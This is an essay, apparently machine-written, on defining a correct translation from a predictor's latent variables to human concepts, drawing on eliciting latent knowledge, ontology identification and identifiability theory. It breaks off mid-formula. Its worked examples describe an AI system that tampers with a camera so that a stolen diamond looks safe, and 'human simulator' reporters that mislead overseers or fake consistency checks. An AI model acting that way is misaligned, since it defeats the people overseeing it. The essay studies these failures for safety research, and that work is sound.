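# What would make a translation from a predictor's latent variables to human concepts correct?

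## What is being translated, and what must a definition of "correct" do?

A predictor is a trained model that forecasts observations. For example, it might take the footage a camera has recorded so far and a list of planned actions, and output the footage the camera will record next. To do this well, it usually has to represent more than footage, because what the camera records depends on things like where the objects in the room are, who is about to come through the door and whether the lens is clean. A latent variable is a quantity inside the model that helps predict observations but is not itself an observation. People have latent variables too. Nobody sees a magnetic field or another person's mood, but both help explain what people do see.

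The predictor's latent variables need not match the human's variables, because training favours whatever variables make the forecasts accurate. Someone who wants to learn from the predictor whether a diamond is still in a room therefore needs a translation, a function from the state of the predictor's latent variables to values of the human's variables, such as "diamond" and "room". A great many such functions exist, and nearly all are wrong. Researchers have done much less work on what makes a translation correct than on how to find one.

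### The guarded diamond

The standard setting comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows beyond what observers can see. The report's main example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. The AI system that runs the building searches over sequences of actions, uses a predictor to forecast the camera footage each would produce, and carries out the sequence whose predicted footage looks best by human standards.

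Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and footage can show a diamond on the pedestal when none is there. For example, the actions might swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the lens. More cameras would help up to a point, but a sufficiently clever plan could get around those too. The predictor plausibly already contains the information that would expose the trick, because it could hardly have forecast the footage correctly without some representation of what was going to produce it.

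For concreteness, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor does inference in a Bayes net, a graph in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows into it. One node stands for the action sequence, and two others stand for the first and second parts of the video. The nodes in between may stand for anything from the presence of the diamond to the voltage on a wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the action and the first part of the video at their actual values, computes the joint probability distribution of all the other nodes given those values, and outputs the part of that distribution for the second part of the video. If it forecasts a picture of a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the joint distribution must reflect the tampering somewhere. The human also has a Bayes net, with different nodes.

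The paper concedes that no trained network is likely to be this tidy. It uses Bayes nets anyway because a predictor could work like this, and a method that is supposed to succeed whatever the predictor is like has to succeed here too.

### Two ways to fill in the human's variables

Suppose the human's net has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a separate node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position. A short procedure can translate between the two by searching the positions for the diamond, checking which of the human's options its coordinates fall under, and setting the human's node to that option. This is the intended translation, which reports what the predictor's state implies about the world. Christiano and colleagues call a system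 that computes it the direct translator.

The example is easy because "diamond" is already one of the values the predictor's nodes can take. The human and the predictor differ only in how they divide up space. If the nodes held field strengths instead, someone would first have to specify which arrangements of field strengths are diamonds, and most of the difficulty is in that step.

A rival translation, the human simulator, reports what a human would believe on seeing the predicted observations. It ignores nearly all of the predictor's state, using only the action sequence, the first part of the video and the forecast of the second part. It runs the human's own inference on these and fills in the human's nodes with the result. If a robber hides the theft behind a screen, the direct translator reports that the diamond is in the robber's pack, while the human simulator reports that it is in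 the vault.

The two give the same answer whenever people can tell from the video and the actions what happened, so both fit correctly labelled examples equally well. If some labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them. Making the human better informed doesn't help enough. Christiano and colleagues consider taking labels from the person who planned the tampering, then giving that person AI assistants that speed up science. Each time, they find a better-informed simulator, which they still call a "human simulator", that fits the new labels. An attack on the camera would fool even the simulator of the assisted humans if it exploited a fact about transistors that those humans didn't know.

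The simulator can arise because of ontology mismatch, a difference between the variables that two models use to describe the same world. The standard example is a human who thinks in terms of rigid bodies and an AI that works with atoms. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes this example as useful but unlikely. It also considers a system that predicts society from principles that never refer to individual people. The paper's main concern is a mismatch with no clean description, in which the predictor's variables are neither finer nor coarser than the human's and may not be anything that a person would call a concept.

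They do spell out one mismatch in full. The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step under fixed rules about how many live neighbours a cell has. In the example, these rules are the physics of a whole world, and the predictor represents that world cell by cell. Humans see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From how the counts change, they have worked out a theory of objects, such as a thing of size four that stays still and a thing of size five that moves diagonally, with vague categories like "active" for whatever they cannot explain. Each object is a precise pattern of cells. To say how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time, the intended translator adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories in which the object's pattern is there at that time.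 The human simulator works out the counts each history would produce, applies the human theory to those counts, and reports the probability a human would arrive at.

Nobody would dispute which of the two answers is right. But the intended translator relies on a table that pairs objects with patterns, and Christiano and colleagues supply that table from their own knowledge of both descriptions of the world. They give no general account of what makes it the right table.

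### Finding a translation and defining a correct one

Defining a correct translation is a different problem from training a system to produce one, though the two are easily confused. A definition must say what relation between a predictor, a human's model and a translation makes the translation correct. Training must get a system to compute the intended translation rather than the human simulator. A correct definition might be useless for training, because checking it could take more computation than anyone will ever have. A training method might also happen to produce the intended translation without anyone being able to say what it had achieved, or be sure that it had.

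Most work has gone into training methods. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for instance, describes exposing a language model to overseers of varying quality, in the hope that the model will later answer as it would for an ideal overseer. The paper adopts the existing contrast between direct translator and human simulator unchanged, which is reasonable for its purpose.

The formal treatment by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, makes the division clearer. They do define an honest answer. If an agent's own model of the world is M, and the question concerns a variable Y, then the answer y is honest when no other value of Y is more probable according to M, given what the agent observes:

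Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations), for every possible value y′.

With this definition they prove that training remains hard. If the people or systems that grade the answers make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training strategy that has no preference among equally capable agents may produce one that simulates the graders. The definition works, however, only because it assumes that the agent's model and the true model of the environment contain the same variables, and that every question picks out one of these variables by a shared name. Under these assumptions there is nothing to translate. Friedl and colleagues list this among the limitations and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in one's model of the world. So ELK now has a precise definition for the case without ontology mismatch, but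 the case with mismatch is as open as it was in 2021.

In a footnote to their 2021 account of the intended translation, Christiano and colleagues write that they have no precise way to specify what the translating functions should do, or even a reason to expect that such functions exist. They suggest translating from the predictor to reality and then from reality to the human, but they do not develop the idea. Their formal statement of the problem requires that a solution never give an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer. They do not formally define "knows", and they expect no formal definition of the problem until someone has solved it. Until then, people must judge whether a proposed method has failed. They think research can go ahead anyway, because the methods known so far fail in cases too clear to need a definition.

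That may be a sensible way to organise research, but the same paper runs into the missing definition again later. It considers a predictor so alien that it has none of the familiar nodes, and compares the people who must make sense of it to people whom aliens have given the code that simulates our universe. The true correspondence between the code and everyday life might be obvious once someone found it, but the paper does not settle for that possibility. It aims to describe how people would recognise a correct correspondence for any Bayes net, even if nobody would ever have time to carry out the procedure.

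Much the same need arises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. When a human concept is a very complicated function of a network's internal state, researchers can easily read into the network the structure they hope to find, so they need a way to choose between rival interpretations. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) argues that a full statement of the checks to use in that choice would already be a plausible solution to ELK. If this is right, a definition of correctness would be very useful in practice.

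The question is older than ELK. Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces the model in which its programmers stated that goal. For example, an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, and that understands temperature as the movement of atoms, has a problem once it adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms. De Blanc proposed constructing a function from the new model's states to the old model's states and applying the old goal to the result. That function is a translation in the sense used here, with the new model in the predictor's place. Pärnpuu (2016), in a philosophy thesis titled *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits de Blanc with the first definition of the problem. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website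 that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started, introduced the example of an agent that is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond is carbon whose atoms each bond to four other carbon atoms. Even with a goal this precise, the programmers might be wrong about what carbon is ultimately made of, or they might know that and still not know where in the agent's model to look for it. ELK inherits the second difficulty. John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), put the question most generally: which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what does "correspond" mean? Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the same problem as ontology identification, and ARC, when it announced their report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and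 a human's. Wentworth has since worked on when such a mapping is possible. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee it for two agents who have learned different models of the same environment.

### What a criterion has to do

A criterion of correctness is a rule that takes the predictor, the human's model and a candidate translation, and determines whether the translation is right. It should meet four requirements.

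A criterion for correctness must count the intended translation as right. Nobody has the intended translation for a large trained network, so this can be checked only in worked examples like the grid of positions or the Game of Life. Passing the check is therefore only weak evidence for a criterion, though failing it is strong evidence against. A criterion should also allow for the possibility that no translation is right. Wentworth points out that a person may care about the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, then "ghost" is a latent variable in that person's model that corresponds to nothing in the world, and a criterion that always found some function of the predictor's state to call "ghost" would be defective.

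A definition of "correct" must also exclude the human simulator. The predictor computes its forecast from its latent variables, so anything computed from the forecast, including the simulator's answers, is also a function of the latent variables. The definition therefore can't reject the simulator for using observations instead of latent variables, and it needs another reason. That reason must also exclude better-informed simulators, which make fewer mistakes.

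The third demand is that the criterion apply to any predictor. A rule such as "find the unit in the network that is active when there is a diamond" works only for networks that have such a unit. The Arbital page gives an example of how far this demand reaches. A program might predict an agent's sense data very well by simulating an entire universe, in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and tries to guess the data. To extract the number of real diamonds from that program, a rule would have to decode the simulated universe, then the civilisation's thinking, and then look there for a concept that resembles "diamond". That may be too much to ask. The page also suggests restricting the class of admissible predictors. A criterion for a restricted class would be worth having, provided that someone could tell whether a given predictor belonged to the class.

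Finally, the criterion must not assume the answer. It is true but unhelpful to say that a translation is correct if it gives "diamond present" exactly when the predictor's state represents a diamond as present, because what it takes for the state to represent a diamond is what we need to define. Friedl and colleagues make a similar assumption by using shared variable names, though they do so openly and to study a different question. The mistake is harder to notice when the person who invents an example has already given the predictor's variables helpful names.

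### A model with two latent variables

A very small model is enough to test most proposals. The predictor has two latent variables, each either 0 or 1. The first, a, is 1 if the diamond is present. The second, b, is 1 if someone has tampered with the camera so that it displays a diamond. The picture C, which is the only observation, shows a diamond (C = 1) if either of these is the case:

C = a OR b.

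The human's model has the same structure, C = D OR T, where D means "there is a diamond" and T means "someone has tampered with the camera". A translation must assign a value to D and to T for each of the four possible states of a and b. There are sixteen ways to do this for D and sixteen for T, which makes 256 translations, three of which are of special interest.

The intended translation sets D = a and T = b. The swapped translation sets D = b and T = a, so it reports a diamond when there is tampering and vice versa. The human simulator sets D = C and T = 0, as a trusting observer would. Suppose the observer starts out 90 per cent sure that the diamond is in place, puts the chance of tampering at 1 per cent, and treats the two as independent. The picture will then show a diamond with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.901. If it does, the probability of a diamond is 0.9/0.901, or about 99.9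 per cent, and that of tampering is 0.01/0.901, or about 1.1 per cent, so the observer's best guess is a diamond and no tampering. If the picture shows no diamond, both must be absent, since either one would have put a diamond in the picture.

| State of the predictor | a | b | C | Intended (D = a, T = b) | Swapped (D = b, T = a) | Human simulator (D = C, T = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diamond, camera sound | 0 | 0 | 0 | D = 0, T = 0 | D = 0, T = 0 | D = 0, T = 0 |
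| Diamond, camera sound | 1 | 0 | 1 | D = 1, T = 0 | D = 0, T = 1 | D = 1, T = 0 |
| No diamond, tampering | 0 | 1 | 1 | D = 0, T = 1 | D = 1, T = 0 | D = 1, T = 0 |
| Diamond, tampering | 1 | 1 | 1 | D = 1, T = 1 | D = 1, T = 1 | D = 1, T = 0 |

The human simulator matches the intended translation whenever the camera works. It gets both variables wrong when the diamond is gone and the camera is compromised, which is the theft the vault is meant to prevent. The swapped translation fails even in the most ordinary state. When the diamond is in place and the camera works, it reports a missing diamond and a compromised camera.

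The swapped translation tests whether a criterion can distinguish two variables without relying on a person's independent access to the facts. In this model, a person could expose the swap by visiting the vault once on an ordinary day. But neither of the two models contains that access, and a large predictor will have many variables that differ only in situations where no person has it. For those variables, a swap could be consistent with every label anyone can supply.

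For that test to be fair, the criterion may not use names such as "diamond present" and "tampering", which the inventor of the example attached to a and b. In a trained network, the corresponding items would be unlabelled numbers in an array, and anyone who could label them correctly would already have the translation. De Blanc's first requirement for a map between two models was that it depend on their structure, not on how anyone has labelled their states. The only name the criterion may use is C. The predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and the human looks at the same pictures, so the two models share that variable from the start.

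Without the glosses, the predictor consists of two unnamed variables, x and y, and the rule C = x OR y. Exchanging x and y leaves the rule unchanged but turns the intended translation into the swapped one. A criterion based only on the rule must therefore accept both translations or reject both. A criterion that accepts only one must also use some fact about the predictor, or about its relation to the world, that is true of x but not of y.

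## Is a translation correct if it preserves predictions?

One obvious requirement is that a translation leave predictions unchanged. If the predictor's state implies that the camera will show a diamond, the human's variables should imply the same once the translation has set their values. This requirement refers only to observations, so it doesn't assume we already know which translation is correct. We can also test a translation against the predictor's probabilities, as well as the rule C = x OR y. For example, one of the predictor's unnamed variables may be 1 far more often than the other.

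The criterion can be made more or less strict. A lenient version requires only that the translated values imply the right observation in every state of the predictor. A strict version also requires the translation to reproduce the human's joint distribution. If someone runs the predictor on many inputs and translates each resulting state, each combination of values of the human's variables must appear as often as the human expects. An intermediate version requires a match only for the conditional probabilities the human has good reason to trust, such as the probability that a block is in a certain place given that it was there a moment ago.

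### The same observation in every state

In the model with two latent variables, the picture C is a OR b for the predictor and D OR T for the human. When a and b are both 0, the picture shows no diamond. Only D = 0, T = 0 gives that picture in the human's model, so a translation that preserves predictions must map a = 0, b = 0 to that state. The predictor's other three states all give a picture with a diamond, and each can map to any of the three human states that do the same. This leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the original 256 translations.

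The 27 include the intended translation, the swapped translation, the human simulator and the translation of a paranoid observer. This observer believes that there is never a real diamond and that tampering produces every picture of one (D = 0, T = C).

The same thing happens in models of any size. The lenient criterion only requires a translation to map each of the predictor's states to one of the human's states that produces the same observation. If m of the predictor's states and n of the human's produce a certain observation, there are n^m ways to translate those m states. A real diamond and a fake that looks exactly like it produce the same observation, so the lenient criterion can never determine whether a state should translate to the real diamond or the fake.

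The lenient criterion can rule out the intended translation, so it isn't safe even as a minimum requirement. Suppose the human has never thought of tampering, so that their model is simply C = D. When a thief has taken the diamond and faked the picture, the intended translation gives D = 0. The human's model then implies that the camera shows no diamond, but it does show one, so the intended translation fails the criterion. Only D = C, the human simulator, passes. Real observers will have such gaps in their models, and a capable planner would exploit them.

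### The same probabilities

The strict criterion does better at first. Suppose every latent variable in both models is 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Then each of the predictor's four states has probability 1/4, as does each of the human's. To reproduce the human's probabilities, a translation must map the predictor's four states to four different human states. The picture already fixes one of these pairs, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to match the rest. The criterion excludes the human simulator because it never reports tampering, while the human expects tampering half the time.

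Let a XOR b be the variable that is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Any two of the variables a, b and a XOR b are independent, each is 1 half the time, and joining any two with OR gives a OR b. So D can be any of the three and T can be either of the other two, which gives the six translations. The translation D = a, T = a XOR b, for instance, fits every probability in both models and is always right about the diamond, but it reports tampering on ordinary days when the diamond is in place and the camera is sound.

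One might hope that the trouble comes from making all the probabilities equal. Suppose instead that the human expects the diamond to be there with probability 0.9 and expects tampering with probability 0.1. The AI system, however, selects plans for good-looking footage, and most of its plans lose the diamond and fake the picture. They make a true with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9. If the variables are independent in both models, the probabilities are these:

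| Values of the two variables | Predictor (a, b) | Human (D, T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| 0, 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| 1, 1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

The predictor's state a = 0, b = 1 has probability 0.81, so it must go to the only human state with that probability, D = 1, T = 0. In the same way, a = 1, b = 0 must go to D = 0, T = 1. The picture requires a = 0, b = 0 to go to D = 0, T = 0, which leaves D = 1, T = 1 for a = 1, b = 1. The only possible translation is therefore the swapped one. In 81 per cent of cases, it reports that the diamond is safe and the camera is sound when the diamond is gone.

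The probability of a diamond in the picture is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 under both models, so a human who tallied the footage would find their expectations confirmed and have no warning. If the plans had been harmless, with a at 0.9 and b at 0.1, the same calculation would have selected the intended translation. So the strict criterion works here when the human is already right about how often things go wrong. When the predictor is more accurate than the human about this, the criterion counts their disagreement as a translation error.

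The example also shows how a human simulator can pass the strict test. A reporter is a system that answers questions about the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a competition for proposed solutions, describes a reporter that uses this state only as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds a human would consider consistent with the observations. On seeing a diamond in the picture, the human in the example would give a probability of 0.81/0.91, or 89 per cent, to a real diamond and a sound camera, about 10 per cent to a real diamond and tampering, and about 1 per cent to tampering without a diamond. The predictor's three states with C = 1 have the same three probabilities, so a reporter that assigns one possible world to each state, in the matching proportions, is the same as the swapped translation. Using the state as a random seed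 also defeats a proposal from some entrants to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state even when the observations stay the same.

### Probabilities the human has reason to trust

People may be badly wrong about how often an AI system will tamper with a camera and still know how cameras work. This suggests the compromise of testing a translation only against the beliefs they trust. Suppose the human trusts only that a picture shows a diamond exactly when there is a diamond or tampering, and that diamonds and tampering are independent. The first belief alone still allows the 27 translations. Adding independence, with the probabilities from the table, leaves four: the intended translation, the swapped translation, the human simulator and the paranoid translation. The last two pass only because a variable that never changes is independent of everything, and they are ruled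 out if the human also trusts that diamonds and tampering both occur sometimes. The compromise therefore readmits the intended translation, which the strict criterion had rejected, but does not rule out the swapped one.

Christiano and colleagues describe consistency in roughly this way. They also allow for vaguer knowledge, such as that A is more probable given B than otherwise, or that a conditional probability lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. They admit that it is very unclear how to set up such requirements in general, because the requirements must tolerate human errors without becoming trivial. But they worked out one test in detail that detects the ordinary human simulator.

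In the example, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Over some range of situations, the SmartVault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened, so the diamond looks safe about 2 per cent of the time. Some action sequences have an innocent-looking property, X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and begin an attack on the camera. The predictor's probability of tampering given X is 49 per cent. The human can notice X but doesn't see why it matters, so the human's probability stays at 1 per cent. Given X, the predictor's probability that the diamond will look safe is therefore about 50 per cent, while the human's is about 2 per cent.

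The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of the cases with X and a successful defence in 1 per cent. If these are independent, it reports both in about 0.5 per cent. The human simulator works from footage in which the diamond looks safe half the time. To the human, tampering and a successful defence would explain this equally well, and either is enough on its own. The simulator therefore reports each in about 25 per cent of cases but hardly ever reports both. Christiano and colleagues put the rate for both at 0.5 per cent, but it should be about half that. The human gives both a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and at least one a probability of 0.0199, and 0.0001/0.0199 × 50 per cent is 0.25 per cent. If the simulator's reports were independent, it would report both about 6 per cent of the time, so on either figure its reports are strongly negatively correlated, unlike the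 direct translator's.

The correlation comes from the mismatch between the footage and the human's expectations. If the human had overestimated how often the diamond would look safe given X, the simulator's reports would show a positive correlation instead. A test can therefore check which way the human's forecast is wrong and penalise the correlation that human inference would produce. The test also has to allow for real correlations. For example, the SmartVault might have the resources to defend the diamond or to tamper, but not both. The direct translator would then also report a negative correlation, though a weaker one.

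Christiano and colleagues sketch how a reporter could learn to pass this test without translating anything. The reporter starts with the human simulator's distribution over the human's variables. It then looks for some property X of the current input, and two other properties, for which human inference would produce a telltale correlation. It shifts its answers about those two properties in the opposite direction, without changing the implied observations, and repeats this for as many such triples as it needs. To know which way to shift, it must find out where human forecasts go wrong, which may require only a model somewhat better than the human's.

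For example, given X, the faking reporter could report tampering alone in 20.7 per cent of cases, a safe diamond alone in 20.7 per cent and both in 8.6 per cent. The diamond still looks safe in 50 per cent of cases, as it should. Tampering and a safe diamond each have a probability of 29.3 per cent, and 0.293 × 0.293 is 0.086, so they are no longer correlated. But the reporter's probability that the diamond is safe is 29 per cent, while the predictor's is 1 per cent. Such a reporter could even look more consistent than the direct translator by overcorrecting, and Christiano and colleagues do not know whether this rules out the approach.

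In fact a whole range of answers passes. If t is the reported probability of tampering given X and d that of a safe diamond, independence and the footage together require only that

(1 − t)(1 − d) = 0.5.

The direct translator's figures of 49 and 1 per cent satisfy this equation up to rounding. So do the faking reporter's figures, and so do 1 and 49 per cent, which would mean that X protects the diamond. They can all fit because there is only one equation for two unknowns. Christiano and colleagues suspect that every set of consistency checks can be cheated somehow, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They think that choosing among consistent stories also requires something like a preference for simple ones.

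### Adding a sensor

A second observation can supply a second equation. Suppose a visitor touches the pedestal, and let V be 1 if they feel a diamond. In the human's model V = D, and in the predictor V = a, so a translation that preserves both observations must set D = a. When there is no diamond, preserving the picture also determines T. In the two states with a diamond, the picture shows it whether or not anyone has tampered, so T can take either value in each, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 translations.

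The swapped translation, the human simulator and the paranoid translation now fail. The four translations that remain are all right about the diamond and disagree only about whether someone has tampered with the camera while the diamond was in place. For someone who just wants to keep the diamond, this is nearly a complete success. The visitor's touch also exposes the error of the person whose expectations were the reverse of the truth, because the visitor will feel a diamond 10 per cent of the time, not 90. No translation now meets the strict criterion for that person, because a translation must set D = a to preserve the touch, and a has the wrong probability.

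All of this depends on V = D, which means that nobody can fool the visitor. Christiano and colleagues treat a person who checks the vault and writes a report as one more sensor, and in their worst case the AI system incapacitates that person and writes the report itself. To allow for this, we can give each model a third latent variable, f in the predictor and F in the human's model, which is 1 when the report of a touch is fake. Then V = a OR f, and for the human V = D OR F. Both sensors now indicate a diamond in five of each model's eight states. Four of these contain a real diamond, and in the fifth the diamond is missing and both sensors are compromised. Each of the predictor's five states can go to any of the human's five, so 5⁵ = 3,125 translations preserve the observations, and many of them report a safe diamond in the state that matters most, where it is missing. A new sensor separates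 two states only if it responds to them differently, and the tampering that people worry about leaves no difference for any sensor to detect.

### Identifiability

Statisticians have long studied a closely related problem called identifiability. A model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters give the same distribution over observations. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can reveal either μ or σ. Similarly, the vault's camera reveals only the product (1 − t)(1 − d), not the individual factors.

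Suppose the predictor and the human's model are two parameter settings of one flexible model, and they make the same predictions about observations. If the flexible model were identifiable, the two would have to share their latent variables, and agreement in predictions would be enough to align them. Most flexible models are not identifiable, so the two can make the same predictions with different latent variables.

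The oldest example is factor analysis, which explains observed quantities as weighted sums of independent, normally distributed factors. If the factors have equal variance, a plot of their values is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. We can therefore rotate the factors, adjust the weights to compensate and get exactly the same predictions, even though each new factor is a mixture of the old ones. When the factors are not normally distributed, the cloud is not round, and independent component analysis (ICA) uses its shape to recover the factors from linear mixtures, up to their order, sign and scale.

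If the mixing can be nonlinear, the freedom returns in a worse form. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions unless something limits the mixing function. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the basic construction to Georges Darmois in 1952. Given two observed quantities, the first serves as one latent variable. The other latent variable is the rank of the second quantity among all cases in which the first has the same value. This rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the first quantity is, so the two latent variables are independent, and together they determine both observations. Starting from almost any mixture of the two quantities would give another pair that works just as well.

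*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this that applies directly to learned models. Any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density can be transformed one-to-one, in infinitely many ways, into new variables that have the same joint distribution but each depend on every old variable. A model that uses the new variables makes the same predictions. The variable a XOR b is a similar but simpler case, since it mixes a and b but has the same probabilities as either. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

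### Which assumptions restore it

*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), a set of notes on the subject, says that restoring identifiability requires extra structure. The most common addition is another observed variable, such as a time, a class label or an experimental condition. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, assume that the latent variables are independent given this extra variable and that their distributions change enough as it changes. Any rival set of latent variables must then be independent at every value of the extra variable, and a set that mixes the original variables together will generally fail this test for some value. Under some further conditions, this recovers the latent variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The transformation can lose information. Hyvärinen and colleagues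 note that the simplest models of this type recover only the square of each variable, so 2 and −2 become the same.

Others restrict how latent variables affect observations. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that no extra variable is necessary if each observation depends on only some of the latent variables, in a suitable pattern. The result is again unique up to order and a transformation of each variable. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) specifies the required pattern more precisely. One of its conditions for isolating a latent variable is a set of observations that together depend on every latent variable, with only one of them depending on the variable in question. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) instead compares classes of data. Concepts whose distributions differ between classes in the right way can be identified individually, while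 the rest can be identified only as a group.

*Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) uses two assumptions in place of extra variables or sparse dependence. The latent variables must follow a known distribution with a kink, such as the sharp peak of the Laplace distribution, and the mixing function must be very smooth (real analytic). A smooth function can't create or remove a kink, so any alternative latent variables must have their kinks in the same places, which forces them to be the original variables up to order, sign and a shift. Both assumptions are necessary. Manring and Huang also point out a practical weakness, which is that smooth functions can approximate the scrambled solutions arbitrarily closely over a bounded range. A theorem that excludes a wrong answer may therefore still admit others that are almost indistinguishable from it.

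Some of this work is about language models. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) assumes a linear relation between concepts and what we observe of the model, and shows that the concepts are then unique up to order and scale.

An unknown order is harmless in most applications, because someone can look at the recovered variables and name them, but in translation the naming is the whole task. The human's model often determines the order. If D affects the visitor's touch and T does not, only one order fits. But if the two variables have the same role, as D and T do when the camera is the only sensor, then "unique up to order" allows the swap that misled the human with the reversed expectations. The values of a discrete variable can also be ambiguous. A result in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) recovers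 a latent variable only up to a relabelling of its values, which by itself would not distinguish "present" from "absent".

A more serious limitation is that most of these theorems require different latent states to produce different observations, at least before noise is added. Successful tampering violates this requirement by definition. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) removes it for models whose latent variables come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters and are turned into observations by a piecewise linear function, as in many neural networks. In these models, several latent states can give the same observation. Wu assumes, among other things, that no linear change of coordinates (with or without a shift) maps the mixture onto itself. Then any two such models that predict the same observations differ only by a single change of coordinates of that type, and inferences about the latent variables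 carry over from one to the other. This result is close to what a criterion of correctness needs, and it shows that translation can be possible even when different latent states give identical observations. However, it assumes there are no symmetries like the one between a and b when both have probability 1/2, and it is hard to check whether a real predictor has any.

Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, take a different approach and measure how much ambiguity is left. In their model there are p yes-or-no observations, and the probability of each "yes" depends on a weighted sum of the latent variables. Nothing restricts the distribution of the latent variables. Exact identifiability then fails for almost every choice of weights, because a suitable change in the latent distribution can hide any sufficiently small change in the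 weights. Fixing the mean, the variance and any finite number of further moments does not help. But Cui and Xu also prove, under some regularity conditions and ignoring rotations, that the difference between any two sets of weights that fit the same observations is at most

C exp(−c (log p)²),

where C and c are positive constants. As p grows, this shrinks faster than any power of 1/p. With many observations, the remaining ambiguity becomes too small to matter for most purposes.

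This is the best argument for answering the problem with more sensors, and it covers the ordinary situation in which sensors respond to different things in different ways. It fails if tampering shifts every sensor exactly as a diamond would, because the sensors then respond only to the sum of the two variables, and no number of sensors can separate the two. Someone who could change one variable directly inside the predictor would have another kind of evidence, which forecasts alone do not provide.

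All these theorems also assume that the models being compared give the same distribution over observations, which is false for a human and a strong predictor. In ARC's example, given X, the human expects the diamond to look safe in 2 per cent of cases and the predictor expects 50 per cent. Such gaps are the reason for consulting the predictor. The human could try to revise their model until it forecasts as well as the predictor, but the model that forecasts best may be the kind Christiano and colleagues fear, which has no variable for the diamond.

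## Is it correct if it preserves causal structure and dynamics?

People also have beliefs about how things depend on one another. For example, a diamond stays where it is unless something moves it, and its presence affects the picture, not the other way round. A criterion can require a translation to preserve this structure. If the human's graph has an arrow from D to C, the latent variables that determine D should influence those that produce C. The order of events should match too. Let T₁ be one time step in the predictor, T₀ one time step in the human's model and φ the translation. Then for every state s of the predictor,

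T₀(φ(s)) = φ(T₁(s)).

If a translation preserves dynamics, translating the predictor's state and then running the human's model forward should give the same result as running the predictor forward and then translating. This requirement can distinguish states that look the same now but lead to different observations later.

### De Blanc's bisimulation method

In 2011, de Blanc proposed a function for carrying an agent's goal from an old model to a new one, and this function makes the idea quantitative. Both models have a finite number of hidden states, and they have the same actions and observations. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each current state to each next state, and a matrix A gives the probability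 of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model, which here is the human's, and 1 marks the new model, which here is the predictor.

The translation φ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. De Blanc wanted φ to be an isomorphism (an exact one-to-one match) when the models have the same structure, and close to an isomorphism when they have nearly the same structure. The method therefore also looks for a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. To test how well each model can stand in for the other, the method starts from a state of the new model, translates it to the old model, applies the old model's transition, translates back and compares the result with the new model's own transition. It repeats this with the roles exchanged, and also compares the observations that the two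 models predict. Computer scientists call two systems bisimilar if each can match the other's behavior step by step.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) measures the mismatch. It is zero if the distributions P and Q are the same, and infinite if Q gives probability zero to something that P allows. Summing it over all starting states, the method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

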